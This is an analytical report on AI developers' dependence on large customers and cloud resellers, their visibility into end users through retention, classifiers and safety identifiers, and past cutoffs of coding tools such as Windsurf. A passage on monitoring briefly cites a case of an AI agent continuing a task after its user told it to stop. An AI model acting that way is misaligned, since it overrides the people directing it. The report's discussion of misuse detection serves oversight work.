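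The three camps also disagree about what developers can see and whether they should see more. A developer can act only on misuse it detects, and one that prefers not to know may leave gaps in its monitoring. Ramzanali and Wheeler worry instead that a developer will study its customers' data and copy their products. Better visibility would help a developer catch a criminal who uses a customer's coding tool, but the developer could also use the same records to decide which of the tool's features to imitate.

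When a developer cuts off a large customer that is also a rival, this fits both the view that large customers can be policed and the view that developers already have too much power over them, so it does little to decide between the two. The most useful evidence would be a case where a developer cut off a large customer for misuse and the two were not competitors. Without such a case, the best evidence would be records of steps milder than cutting off access.

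Those who expect developers to be lenient with large customers can point to auditors, who depend on fees from the companies they inspect. Those who worry about developers' power over customers can point to internet providers, which have slowed down services that competed with their own. An AI developer can depend on revenue from a coding tool that competes with its own, so evidence from either industry covers only part of the developer's incentives.

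## How much revenue comes from a few customers

In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that two customers supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $4 billion in annualised revenue. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the two together were spending about $100 million a month, or 30% of Anthropic's sales. That August, VentureBeat named them as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, nobody had confirmed this and some investors had guessed at those names.

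*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two customers, which the prospectus did not name, each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. GitHub and Cursor are sensible guesses. GitHub had offered Claude in Copilot since 2024, and Cursor said in 2025 that its more expensive subscriptions depended on multi-year deals with Anthropic and other developers.

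The Information's 30% and the prospectus's 24% can both be right. Anthropic's sales grew so fast that the last three months of 2025 brought in about $2 billion of the year's $4.6 billion. If the two customers' spending grew more slowly than other customers' spending in those months, their share of the full year's sales would be lower than their share in the summer. The two figures may also refer to different pairs of customers.

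### Which customers a company has to disclose

If a single customer supplies 10% or more of a public company's revenue, the US accounting standard on segment reporting requires the company to disclose that fact and the amount, but not the customer's name. The company must count customers it knows to be under common control as one, so if GitHub Copilot was one of the two, its 12% would include anything else that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, bought from Anthropic.

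The threshold is a percentage, so it rises with the company's sales. A customer had to spend about $459 million to reach it in 2025, and $3.3 billion, about seven times as much, in the first nine months of 2026. A customer could have tripled its spending and still fallen below the threshold, so that it no longer appeared in the disclosure.

### Smaller shares and larger bills

No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, McEachran reported, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. The 2025 figure of 24% covers two customers rather than five, so the two totals can't be compared directly. But the two largest customers in 2026 must have supplied between about 10% and 20% together, because neither exceeded 10% and the top five averaged about 5% each. The share supplied by the two largest customers therefore fell from 2025.

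The top five customers' share of revenue also fell during 2026. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five. Their share over the first nine months was 25%, so it must have been at least about 29% in the first half.

In dollars, the trend is the opposite. The top five customers spent about $3.6 billion in the third quarter. They averaged roughly $710 million each, which is more than either of the two largest customers spent in all of 2025.

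Below the top five customers, spending drops quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers spent more than $10 million in the twelve months to September, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million, and more than 11,900 spent over $100,000. Sacra put the last group's total at $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The five largest customers account for at least roughly a third of that total, while a customer that spends $10 million a year supplies about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue. If fear of losing revenue makes Anthropic lenient, the effect should show up in a handful of accounts and be very hard to detect in the rest.

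That handful of customers could change. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending around nine times as much. A medium-sized customer that grows that fast for another year will become a very large one. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the share of revenue from certain customers "may increase in the future", but most prospectuses include warnings like this, so it may not be a forecast.

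### Sales through cloud resellers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' platforms. Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, and the Chinese finance site 金融界 published the figures for sales through Amazon and Google in *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). In the table, the revenue for 2023 to 2025 comes from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), the 2026 revenue from Sacra, and the 2026 share from McEachran.

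| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud resellers | Sales through cloud resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.242 billion | 48% | about $16 billion |

The share more than quadrupled in two years and then levelled off. Amazon and Google's combined share may have fallen, because McEachran attributed the 2025 share to those two companies but the 2026 share to Anthropic's cloud providers in general, which could include Microsoft.

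A reseller's share of revenue, unlike a customer's, combines the spending of a great many buyers. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the bank is Anthropic's customer, and Amazon handles the order and payment. No single buyer's decision could therefore remove the $16 billion. The customer and reseller shares also overlap. If a coding tool company buys Claude through Google, that spending counts in both, so adding 25% to 48% would count some of the money twice.

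If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would lose only the buyers who didn't then get Claude another way. Some buyers would sign up with Anthropic directly within days. Others use Amazon because their company has already approved it as a supplier. They might need months to approve another supplier, or might switch to another model that Amazon offers. Nobody outside these companies knows how many buyers would do each.

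In 2025 Anthropic paid the resellers about $351 million in commission, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales, by Reuters' calculation. At the same rate, it would owe about $2.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The commission gives resellers their own reason to dislike suspensions, since they lose 16 cents for every dollar of their customers' spending that Anthropic turns away. It also gives Anthropic less reason to avoid suspending a reseller's customer, who is worth about a sixth less to it than one that spends the same amount directly.

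Resellers also hold some of Anthropic's money for a time. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and resellers were responsible for collecting 60% of it, or about $545 million, up from 42% a year before. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay there could hurt its cash flow, even though its contracts are with the customers. That was a serious sum for a company that had lost $8 billion on its operations that year. By September 2026 Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so this exposure has probably shrunk even if the resellers' share has kept rising.

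All these shares depend on an accounting choice. Anthropic records the full price of a sale through a reseller as revenue and treats the commission as a marketing cost. OpenAI records some of its cloud sales after deducting the reseller's cut, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it follows established rules because it sets the price and delivers the service. Subtracting the commission would lower the resellers' share for 2025 from 47% to about 43%. It would also raise the share of any large customer that buys directly. A $550 million account, for example, would go from 12% to 13%. These corrections are small, but anyone comparing the two developers would have to make them.

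### How easily customers can leave

Even large customers can leave easily. Reuters found a warning in the September draft that many of Anthropic's largest customers had no long-term contract. QbitAI read that warning as applying to large customers other than the top two. If so, the top two may have signed longer contracts, which would fit Cursor's remark about multi-year deals if Cursor was one of them.

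Anthropic's discounts for multi-year minimum spending have had modest results so far. Revenue that customers had contracted for but Anthropic had not yet earned rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June 2026 to $13.8 billion in September, while quarterly revenue rose 47%. As a share of quarterly revenue, these contracts fell from about 93% to about 81%, so customers were slightly less committed to Anthropic relative to their spending.

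A customer can also leave gradually. Cursor has offered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside Claude, and GitHub Copilot lets users and companies choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Or a customer can stay with Anthropic and cut its bill by moving simpler requests to a smaller model. According to Sacra, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much.

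Cheaper substitutes have also become more acceptable to businesses. The American company Fireworks offers Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on servers in the United States with zero data retention, so a company that would never send its source code to China can still use the model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Spellbook's move to OpenAI are earlier examples of customers turning elsewhere.

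However, the 900% retention figure suggests that customers are not leaving in large numbers. It is an average weighted by spending, so growth in other accounts could hide the departure of a few big ones. It also comes from a year when AI spending was rising everywhere. Still, few customers seem to have left, and Anthropic's staff presumably know that when they decide how seriously to take a customer's threat to leave.

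### Computing that Anthropic must pay for anyway

Anthropic's own suppliers have not given it the same freedom. By November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reported that about half falls due before 2031 and almost all of the rest by 2045. At the end of 2025, the commitments for hosting and computing that Anthropic could not cancel had stood at $54.6 billion. (The two totals cover somewhat different things, since the later one includes leases that have yet to begin.)

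These deals vary in how binding they are. In the September draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. It could not avoid paying about 80% of that, either because it couldn't cancel or because it owed the money regardless of usage. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) quotes the draft on the Google terms: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

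Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total in the year from September 2026. Without further growth, its revenue for a year would be $67.8 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue. That would not quite cover these commitments, let alone salaries and other expenses. The $13.8 billion that customers had promised would cover a fifth of the commitments, even if it all arrived within the year. Anthropic also has $95.6 billion in cash, but it still needs its revenue to keep rising. If it suspended a customer that spends $3 billion a year, it would have to explain the setback to investors.

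The same accounts help show how much money a developer saves when it stops serving a customer, which the leniency argument left out. Kahn reported that answering customers' requests cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so cutting off the average customer saves very little. In the earlier example of a $550 million account, allowing for this saving lowers the threshold from $550 million to about $470 million if Anthropic recovers none of the revenue, and from $110 million to about $94 million if it recovers 80%. Large customers with discounts are probably less profitable than average, and those who buy through a reseller certainly are, so their thresholds would be even lower.

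If Anthropic suspended a customer, it could still use the chips that had served that customer to train its next model, although this would bring in no revenue. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months, four times what it spent on serving customers.

### Suppliers that are also resellers and investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's customers as well as its investors, suppliers of computing power and resellers of Claude, according to 金融界. SpaceX, which owns Cursor, supplies computing power through its AI business. The commitments below are those in the September draft, as Dina reported them.

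| Company | Anthropic's computing commitment | Resells Claude | Uses Claude in its own business or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Yes | Yes, including in GitHub Copilot |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion, through 2029 | Not reported | Yes, in Cursor |

The sums have grown since. Google's was $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and $121.3 billion in the amended version a week later. Even the September figures are far larger than what any of these companies could be paying for Claude. If Cursor spent $1 billion a year, SpaceX's deal would be worth more than 80 times as much, and Anthropic's decisions about Cursor would matter little by comparison.

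Dina described the SpaceX agreement as easier to leave than the others, which makes the relationship looser than the headline figure suggests. It isn't clear which side this favours. Anthropic could replace SpaceX's chips if a dispute over Cursor escalated, but only if another supplier had chips to sell.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that depending on a few partners creates conflicts of interest and could harm its access to computing. It said the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. If a reseller promoted Claude less after an unwelcome suspension, Anthropic would have trouble proving that the two were connected.

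But these companies stand to gain a lot financially from Anthropic's success. Rijo noted that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than it earned from advertising, one of its largest businesses. Google has $121.3 billion in future sales that depend on Anthropic's ability to pay. A supplier that harmed Anthropic to protect one customer would also hurt its own finances.

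### OpenAI and Google

Most of the available figures on customer concentration concern Anthropic. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. What is known of its business suggests that it depends less on intermediaries than Anthropic does. Sacra put ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week in August 2026 and described Anthropic as more focused on businesses and cloud platforms. None of this gives a percentage for OpenAI's largest customer, and because most ChatGPT users pay nothing, the size of the audience is weak evidence of where the revenue comes from.

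Google's parent, Alphabet, is a public company, so it falls under the 10% rule, but the threshold is based on the whole company's revenue. That revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so a customer for its Gemini models would have had to spend $35 billion that year before Alphabet had to disclose it. That is more than Anthropic earned from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026. Google could therefore depend heavily on a few Gemini buyers without its accounts showing it. It could also lose all of them and remain very profitable, so the company as a whole is probably under less pressure than Anthropic to be lenient with a large AI customer. The managers responsible for Gemini's sales might feel more of that pressure.

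## What developers can see of end users

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud resellers, and much of the rest comes from companies with users of their own. These resellers and companies hold part of the information Anthropic would need to recognise someone misusing Claude. How much they hold depends on the channel, the contract and, since June 2026, the model.

### Scanning, storing and linking

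A developer can scan each request as it arrives, using a classifier (a smaller AI model that judges whether text is dangerous), and block the answer. It can also store requests and answers for a while so that software or staff can review them later. And it can link requests from the same person, such as one sent today and forty sent last week. Contracts often prevent storage and linking but rarely restrict scanning.

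Scanning works well on a request that is dangerous by itself, such as one for finished ransomware, but badly on one that innocent people also make. Suppose one user in 10,000 is preparing to break into a company's network, and this user is 1.1 times as likely as anyone else to ask how to list the programs running on a server. A filter that blocked the question would stop about 9,000 innocent users for each attacker.

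Suppose the developer has stored 100 different requests that each point just as weakly towards a break-in, and knows that one person sent them all. Each request multiplies the odds by 1.1, so together they multiply the odds by about 13,800. That turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into about 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance that the user is an intruder, which is enough to justify having a person take a closer look. (Real requests overlap, so the evidence would build up more slowly.) If the developer had stored the same requests without knowing who sent them, they would be scattered among millions of others, and each would be as weak as before. If it could link requests but not store them, it might keep a running score for each user, but its staff would have nothing to read when the score rose.

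Developers give similar reasons for wanting to look at more than one request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which the company's classifiers can detect only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a case in which the user may be innocent, where an AI agent continues a task after the user has told it to stop. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may miss the instruction to stop.

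When someone reports a new jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), a developer that stores traffic can also search the past month's records for other people who used it. Without stored traffic, the developer can only block the method from then on.

### Who holds what in each channel

The table gives the usual arrangement, though individual contracts differ.

| Channel | Who knows the end user | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who runs the misuse filters | Who can suspend one end user |
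|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer, through the user's account | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Direct API | The customer | The developer for about 30 days; the customer if it wishes | The developer; the customer can add its own | The customer; the developer if requests carry a user identifier |
| API with zero data retention | The customer | The customer, if anyone | The developer, usually one exchange at a time | Mainly the customer |
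| Coding tool with its own accounts | The coding tool company | The coding tool company; the developer unless their contract rules it out | The developer; the coding tool company can add its own | The coding tool company; the developer if requests carry a user identifier |
| Cloud reseller | The business that buys from the reseller | Depends on the model and the buyer's settings | The developer; the reseller can add its own | Mainly the business that buys from the reseller |
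| Independent relay | The relay's operator, as far as it asks | The operator if it chooses; perhaps the service that answers | The service that answers | The operator |

A developer can scan, store and link users' chats in its own app. Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats until the consumer deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. If the consumer lets Anthropic train on the chats, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years in a form that leaves out the consumer's identity. Each chat belongs to an account, so Anthropic can close that account without affecting other users.

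When people use a model through the API, the developer still has the text for a time but can't see who wrote it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy, the law requires it to keep them, or the customer has agreed to different terms. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Both companies know which customer's account a request came from, but that account may belong to a firm with thousands of users.

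Zero data retention removes the stored text as well. OpenAI offers it in two versions, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but allows features that need storage, such as saved conversations. Full zero data retention also turns off storage in the main features that answer requests. Customers with either version become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse for staff to review, regardless of the contract.

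Under zero data retention, a developer can still see something of what end users are doing, because its classifiers still run. OpenAI described its existing system as returning a limited signal about the type of activity in an exchange. A developer can presumably count those signals for each account and act when there are too many. The count misses a campaign whose requests raise no signal individually, which is when stored traffic would have helped most.

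If the developer deletes all its records, that may also lower p, the chance that misuse becomes known. If the police trace an attack to a coding tool, they may find evidence in the tool company's logs, but the developer will have no record of what its model contributed.

### Coding tools and clouds

A company that makes a coding tool knows its subscribers' email addresses, payment details and projects, but the AI developer receives all their requests under one account. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Anthropic that with the new safeguards "customer data and identities never leave our side". Cognition meant this to reassure its customers, but the arrangement also limits what Anthropic can do about any one of them. When a tool offers models from several developers, each developer receives only the requests sent to its own model, so the coding tool company may be the only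 one with the whole session.

Anthropic can lose access to traffic even from its own coding product, Claude Code. When a programmer signs in directly, Anthropic's settings apply. But if the programmer's employer connects Claude Code to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud's retention setting applies and any stored data stays with the cloud company.

For most Claude models, the cloud customer's existing settings determine whether anyone stores the text of prompts and answers. Since June, Anthropic has required retention for its most capable models on every platform. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Fable 5 unavailable until the customer chooses a setting that instructs AWS to "retain and share data with model providers", but Anthropic writes that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems read the data where Amazon keeps it. Either way, Anthropic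 can probably see more than it could under its older cloud terms, which gave it usage data but not the text.

Amazon's customers can also choose a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic holds the retained data under the same controls as for its direct API. Anthropic may therefore see much more of one company that uses Claude through Amazon than of another. On Google Cloud, retained data stays with Google. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention must open a separate Azure subscription to use the covered models.

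### Relays

An independent relay is a business that takes requests from the public and forwards them to a model through its own accounts. Customers mostly come for lower prices or more convenient payment. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The connections from user to relay and from relay to developer are both encrypted, but the relay decrypts the request in between. Its operator can read the request, change it or send it to a different model, and the user usually can't check.

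Wu and colleagues compared the relays' answers to knowledge questions with answers from the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was small and not random, and some results changed when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Different answers also don't prove that a relay swapped the model, since changed settings can have the same effect. Still, some people who believe they are using Claude through a cheap relay may be using another model, in which case Anthropic would have no record of their requests.

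Relays may also change a user's request before it reaches the developer. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had added hidden text or only counted tokens differently. Their tests also could not show whether an operator stores its users' messages.

Some intermediaries of this kind share more information with developers. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a service that gives programmers one connection to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its customers can attach a code for each end user, which Vercel passes on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta so that they can act against only the user responsible for abuse.

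### Why customers want developers to see less

Most end users have done nothing wrong, and many of their requests contain other people's secrets. When Anthropic asked large customers why they didn't want it to store their data, companies in regulated industries mentioned privileged legal material, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports. Rules limit who may see these. A bank that lets a new supplier store such data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Factory, a maker of coding agents, called its customers' code and data some of their most valuable intellectual property.

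*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should require companies to collect only the data a task needs by default, and to collect more only with informed consent. Kochar and colleagues worry most about AI agents, which may handle a user's calendar, bank account and medical question in one afternoon and pass details to companies the user has never heard of. Routing services that forward requests to several developers' models can also inspect those details.

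Storing prompts also creates risks, because thieves can steal them, courts can order a company to hand them over, and employees can misuse them. A customer has a further reason to keep its logs to itself if the developer sells a competing product.

But the same researchers acknowledge that when one agent hands work to another, the second may not know whose request it is carrying out. They call the result an accountability vacuum. Regulators need to know which agent acted and for whom.

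The privacy case seems strongest against letting a developer's staff read stored text. It is weaker against linking requests, because a developer needs only some sign that the same person sent all 100 requests, not the person's name.

### Codes that stand for a user

OpenAI asks API customers to give each end user a code, which it calls a safety identifier, and to send it with every request from that user. It suggests making the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, but the string is hard to turn back into the input. For people who try a product without logging in, the customer can send a code for the session instead.

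Hashing an email address into a code only partly protects the user's privacy, because a company that already has the address can hash it and look for a match. If the customer mixes in a secret before hashing, OpenAI can't make that comparison, but it also can't recognise the same person in two different products. Because the customer assigns the codes, they help far more when a user breaks the rules than when the customer does.

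OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. Under its cybersecurity rules for customers without zero data retention, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers have a reason to send identifiers, because the revocation may then apply to the affected user rather than the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a slower process for GPT-5, in which a customer that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

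If one of a coding tool's 200,000 users is trying to break into hospitals, user identifiers let OpenAI cut off that user and notify the tool company's investigators directly. Without identifiers, OpenAI must persuade the company to find the user, block the suspicious requests one by one, or cut off the whole tool, including the other 199,999 users. The risk of losing service entirely should encourage the company to send identifiers, but only if it believes OpenAI would cut it off. A small startup probably believes that, but a customer that supplies a twentieth of a developer's revenue might not. The optional identifier rule is therefore weakest for the customers with the most users.

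A developer could avoid the problem by refusing requests that arrive without an identifier. This would take a large customer little effort, because its software already tracks who is logged in.

### Storage for the most capable models

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its 30-day retention rule now applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching versions of Mythos, and Anthropic may keep the data longer to investigate it or comply with the law. The research firm Forrester advised clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already signed, with no way to opt out.

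Anthropic's staff can't browse the text that the company stores. Automated systems review it by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only through a controlled route, such as after the automated systems have flagged it. Each time they do, the system records the access in a log that they can't alter.

The temporary zero-retention option that Anthropic offered after customers objected covers a company's own internal applications, and certain products built on Claude can extend it to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. An engineer at a bank might therefore use Fable through another company's coding tool without Anthropic storing anything. Scanning continues, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

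The permanent replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it entered public beta in late November. Customers choose separately whether to hold the data themselves, whether to control the encryption keys and whether to have only automated review, so what Anthropic can see can differ a good deal from customer to customer.

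In August, OpenAI was testing its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, with a few customers. It now offers the system to customers that it has approved for zero data retention and that set up their own storage. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, which zero data retention used to prevent. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can suspend the customer based on that signal. A customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI more.

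Anthropic's flags, by contrast, can go to the customer alone. Either system works well for a coding tool company with one criminal among its users, because the company can look up the name and close the account. If the company does nothing, OpenAI's staff still know which customer the alert came from and how severe it was, while Anthropic's staff may not, although Anthropic's automated enforcement still applies.

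OpenAI also has the right to regain some visibility by declaring a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair if the customer is innocent but also gives a customer that is misusing the model time to stop. A developer reluctant to upset a large customer could also choose never to use this right, and outsiders would not know.

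### A company gateway: PayPal

At PayPal, more than 12,000 software developers and hundreds of business applications use AI models through one gateway, software that sits between the company and its model suppliers. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues built the gateway and describe how it works in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026).

A PayPal programmer never has a password for Claude. The programmer's coding agent sends the request to the gateway with a personal token that only works inside PayPal. The gateway checks the programmer's identity, position in the company, permitted models and remaining budget. It then attaches PayPal's credential for the outside supplier and forwards the request. PayPal reaches Claude and Gemini through Google's cloud platform, so Google receives a request from PayPal. When the answer returns, the gateway records the programmer, the model, the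 number of tokens and the price.

For some uses, the gateway also searches the prompt for personal or payment data. It can block the request, delete the data or replace it with placeholders that PayPal can later change back. If the gateway deletes or replaces data, Google and Anthropic receive, scan and perhaps store an edited version of what the programmer wrote.

Suppose a thief steals one programmer's access token and uses Claude to look for weaknesses in other companies' systems. A classifier flags a few of the requests. Google can tell that they came from PayPal, but not whether they came from one person or thirty. If Google suspended PayPal's credential, it would stop thousands of programmers and perhaps some live customer service. If it instead gives PayPal the time and size of each flagged request, PayPal can probably find the stolen access token and cancel it without interrupting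 anyone else's work. At two million requests a day, about 23 arrive each second, and few of those will have used the same model and the same number of text tokens.

PayPal knows its users better than any developer knows the users of a public app. It employs many of them, and its gateway rejects requests it can't check. But the part of the gateway that measures traffic does not save the text. PayPal may later have only a user's name, and a cloud company only the prompts, so neither could reconstruct a thief's campaign alone.

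PayPal wants to catch that thief as much as Anthropic does, since the stolen token also threatens PayPal's own systems. Like PayPal, a relay that sells access to strangers has its own credentials and can hide its users, but it has much less reason to help.

### The nationality order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to stop any foreign national from using them. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order followed the report by Amazon's researchers on a way around Fable's safeguards.

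Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access to Fable 5 and a second model for foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, disabling both models for every customer while keeping its other models available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

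Anthropic could not sort users by nationality even in its own app, where it knows the account and stores the chats. A payment card or an internet address may suggest a country, but a French programmer can live in Ohio. Anthropic knew less about people using its models through the API, for whom it had only a company's name and perhaps a code for each user. A safety identifier would not have helped, because it shows only that two requests came from the same person.

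Some intermediaries could have sorted their own users. A large American employer already has its staff's identity documents and, with a gateway like PayPal's, could restrict a model to certain employees. Arranging this would have taken at least a few days with each customer, but the order allowed no time for that. Access returned first to a set of US organisations, which the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June while the general public was still waiting.

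The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on each cloud. Anthropic told investors that the government might do something similar again, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

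Anthropic was evidently able to withdraw a model within hours from all of its largest customers, including the cloud companies that supply its computing power. It was legally required to do so, so this is poor evidence of how it would treat one of them for breaking Anthropic's rules. But a developer that fails to act against a large customer can't claim that selling through cloud companies makes a cutoff technically impossible.

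## What happened when developers cut off coding tools

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Developers have also withdrawn models voluntarily, or announced that they would, and those decisions are better evidence of how much revenue they are willing to give up. The best-known disputes all involve coding, and the first involved Windsurf.

### Windsurf

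In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, though neither company had confirmed it. Windsurf was growing quickly. Its annual revenue had reached $100 million by April, according to Techzine, but Cursor and GitHub Copilot were larger.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, those two competitors and Cognition's Devin could offer the new models on launch day, but Windsurf could not. In early June, Anthropic also withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice.

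Anthropic spokesperson Steve Mnich said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships" (The American Bazaar, 2025). Co-founder Jared Kaplan, who thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, then confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the cutoff. Neither accused Windsurf or its users of breaking a rule.

Windsurf had some Claude capacity from other companies that run the model, but not enough to meet demand at short notice. It ended direct access to the older Claude models for people on free plans and trials. To soften the loss, it temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

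Anyone could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own API key, and Anthropic kept the revenue from that use. Users told TechCrunch that bringing their own key was more expensive and more complicated than having Claude built in.

Some of Windsurf's users switched to other tools. Ronald Mannak, a startup founder who had used Windsurf since late 2024, moved to Cursor to get Claude 4 more easily. His requests still went to Anthropic, but through a different customer. One person's choice doesn't give a recovery rate (q in the earlier inequality), but moves like his reduce the revenue a developer loses when it cuts off a coding tool whose users want its model.

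OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Within days, on 16 July, Cognition announced that all paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Free users still had to bring their own keys.

Windsurf's quick return helps to separate Anthropic's two reasons, the shortage of computing power and the expected sale to OpenAI. The shortage may have eased a little in six weeks, since Anthropic was expecting more capacity from Amazon. But Cursor and GitHub Copilot had received Claude 4 throughout, and Windsurf got it almost as soon as OpenAI was no longer going to buy the company. So although the shortage may have forced Anthropic to limit some customer's access, it chose Windsurf because of the expected sale.

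The short notice also shows a weakness in customers' contractual protection. Windsurf's contract isn't public, but Anthropic reduced the company's supply and left it with a little direct capacity. A promise of notice before termination, like the 30 days in Anthropic's standard terms, gives a coding tool little protection if the developer can cut its supply to almost nothing in the meantime.

### OpenAI's access to Claude

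On 1 August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

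In this case, OpenAI's own engineers were the end users of Claude, and losing their business can't have mattered much to Anthropic's revenue. Unlike in Windsurf's case, Anthropic did allege a breach, but the alleged breach threatened Anthropic's own position in the market.

### Tools that ran on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic charges individuals a flat monthly fee for Claude and charges businesses for each request they make through the API. Some outside coding tools let people log in with their flat-fee subscriptions by sending requests that appeared to come from Claude Code. In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking these requests. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, wrote that the practice broke the terms of service. He also wrote that the tools produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made users' problems hard to investigate.

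In April Anthropic gave subscribers about a day's notice that their plans would no longer cover use through outside tools, starting with the popular agent OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools. Subscribers could keep using them by paying for the extra usage or by using an API key.

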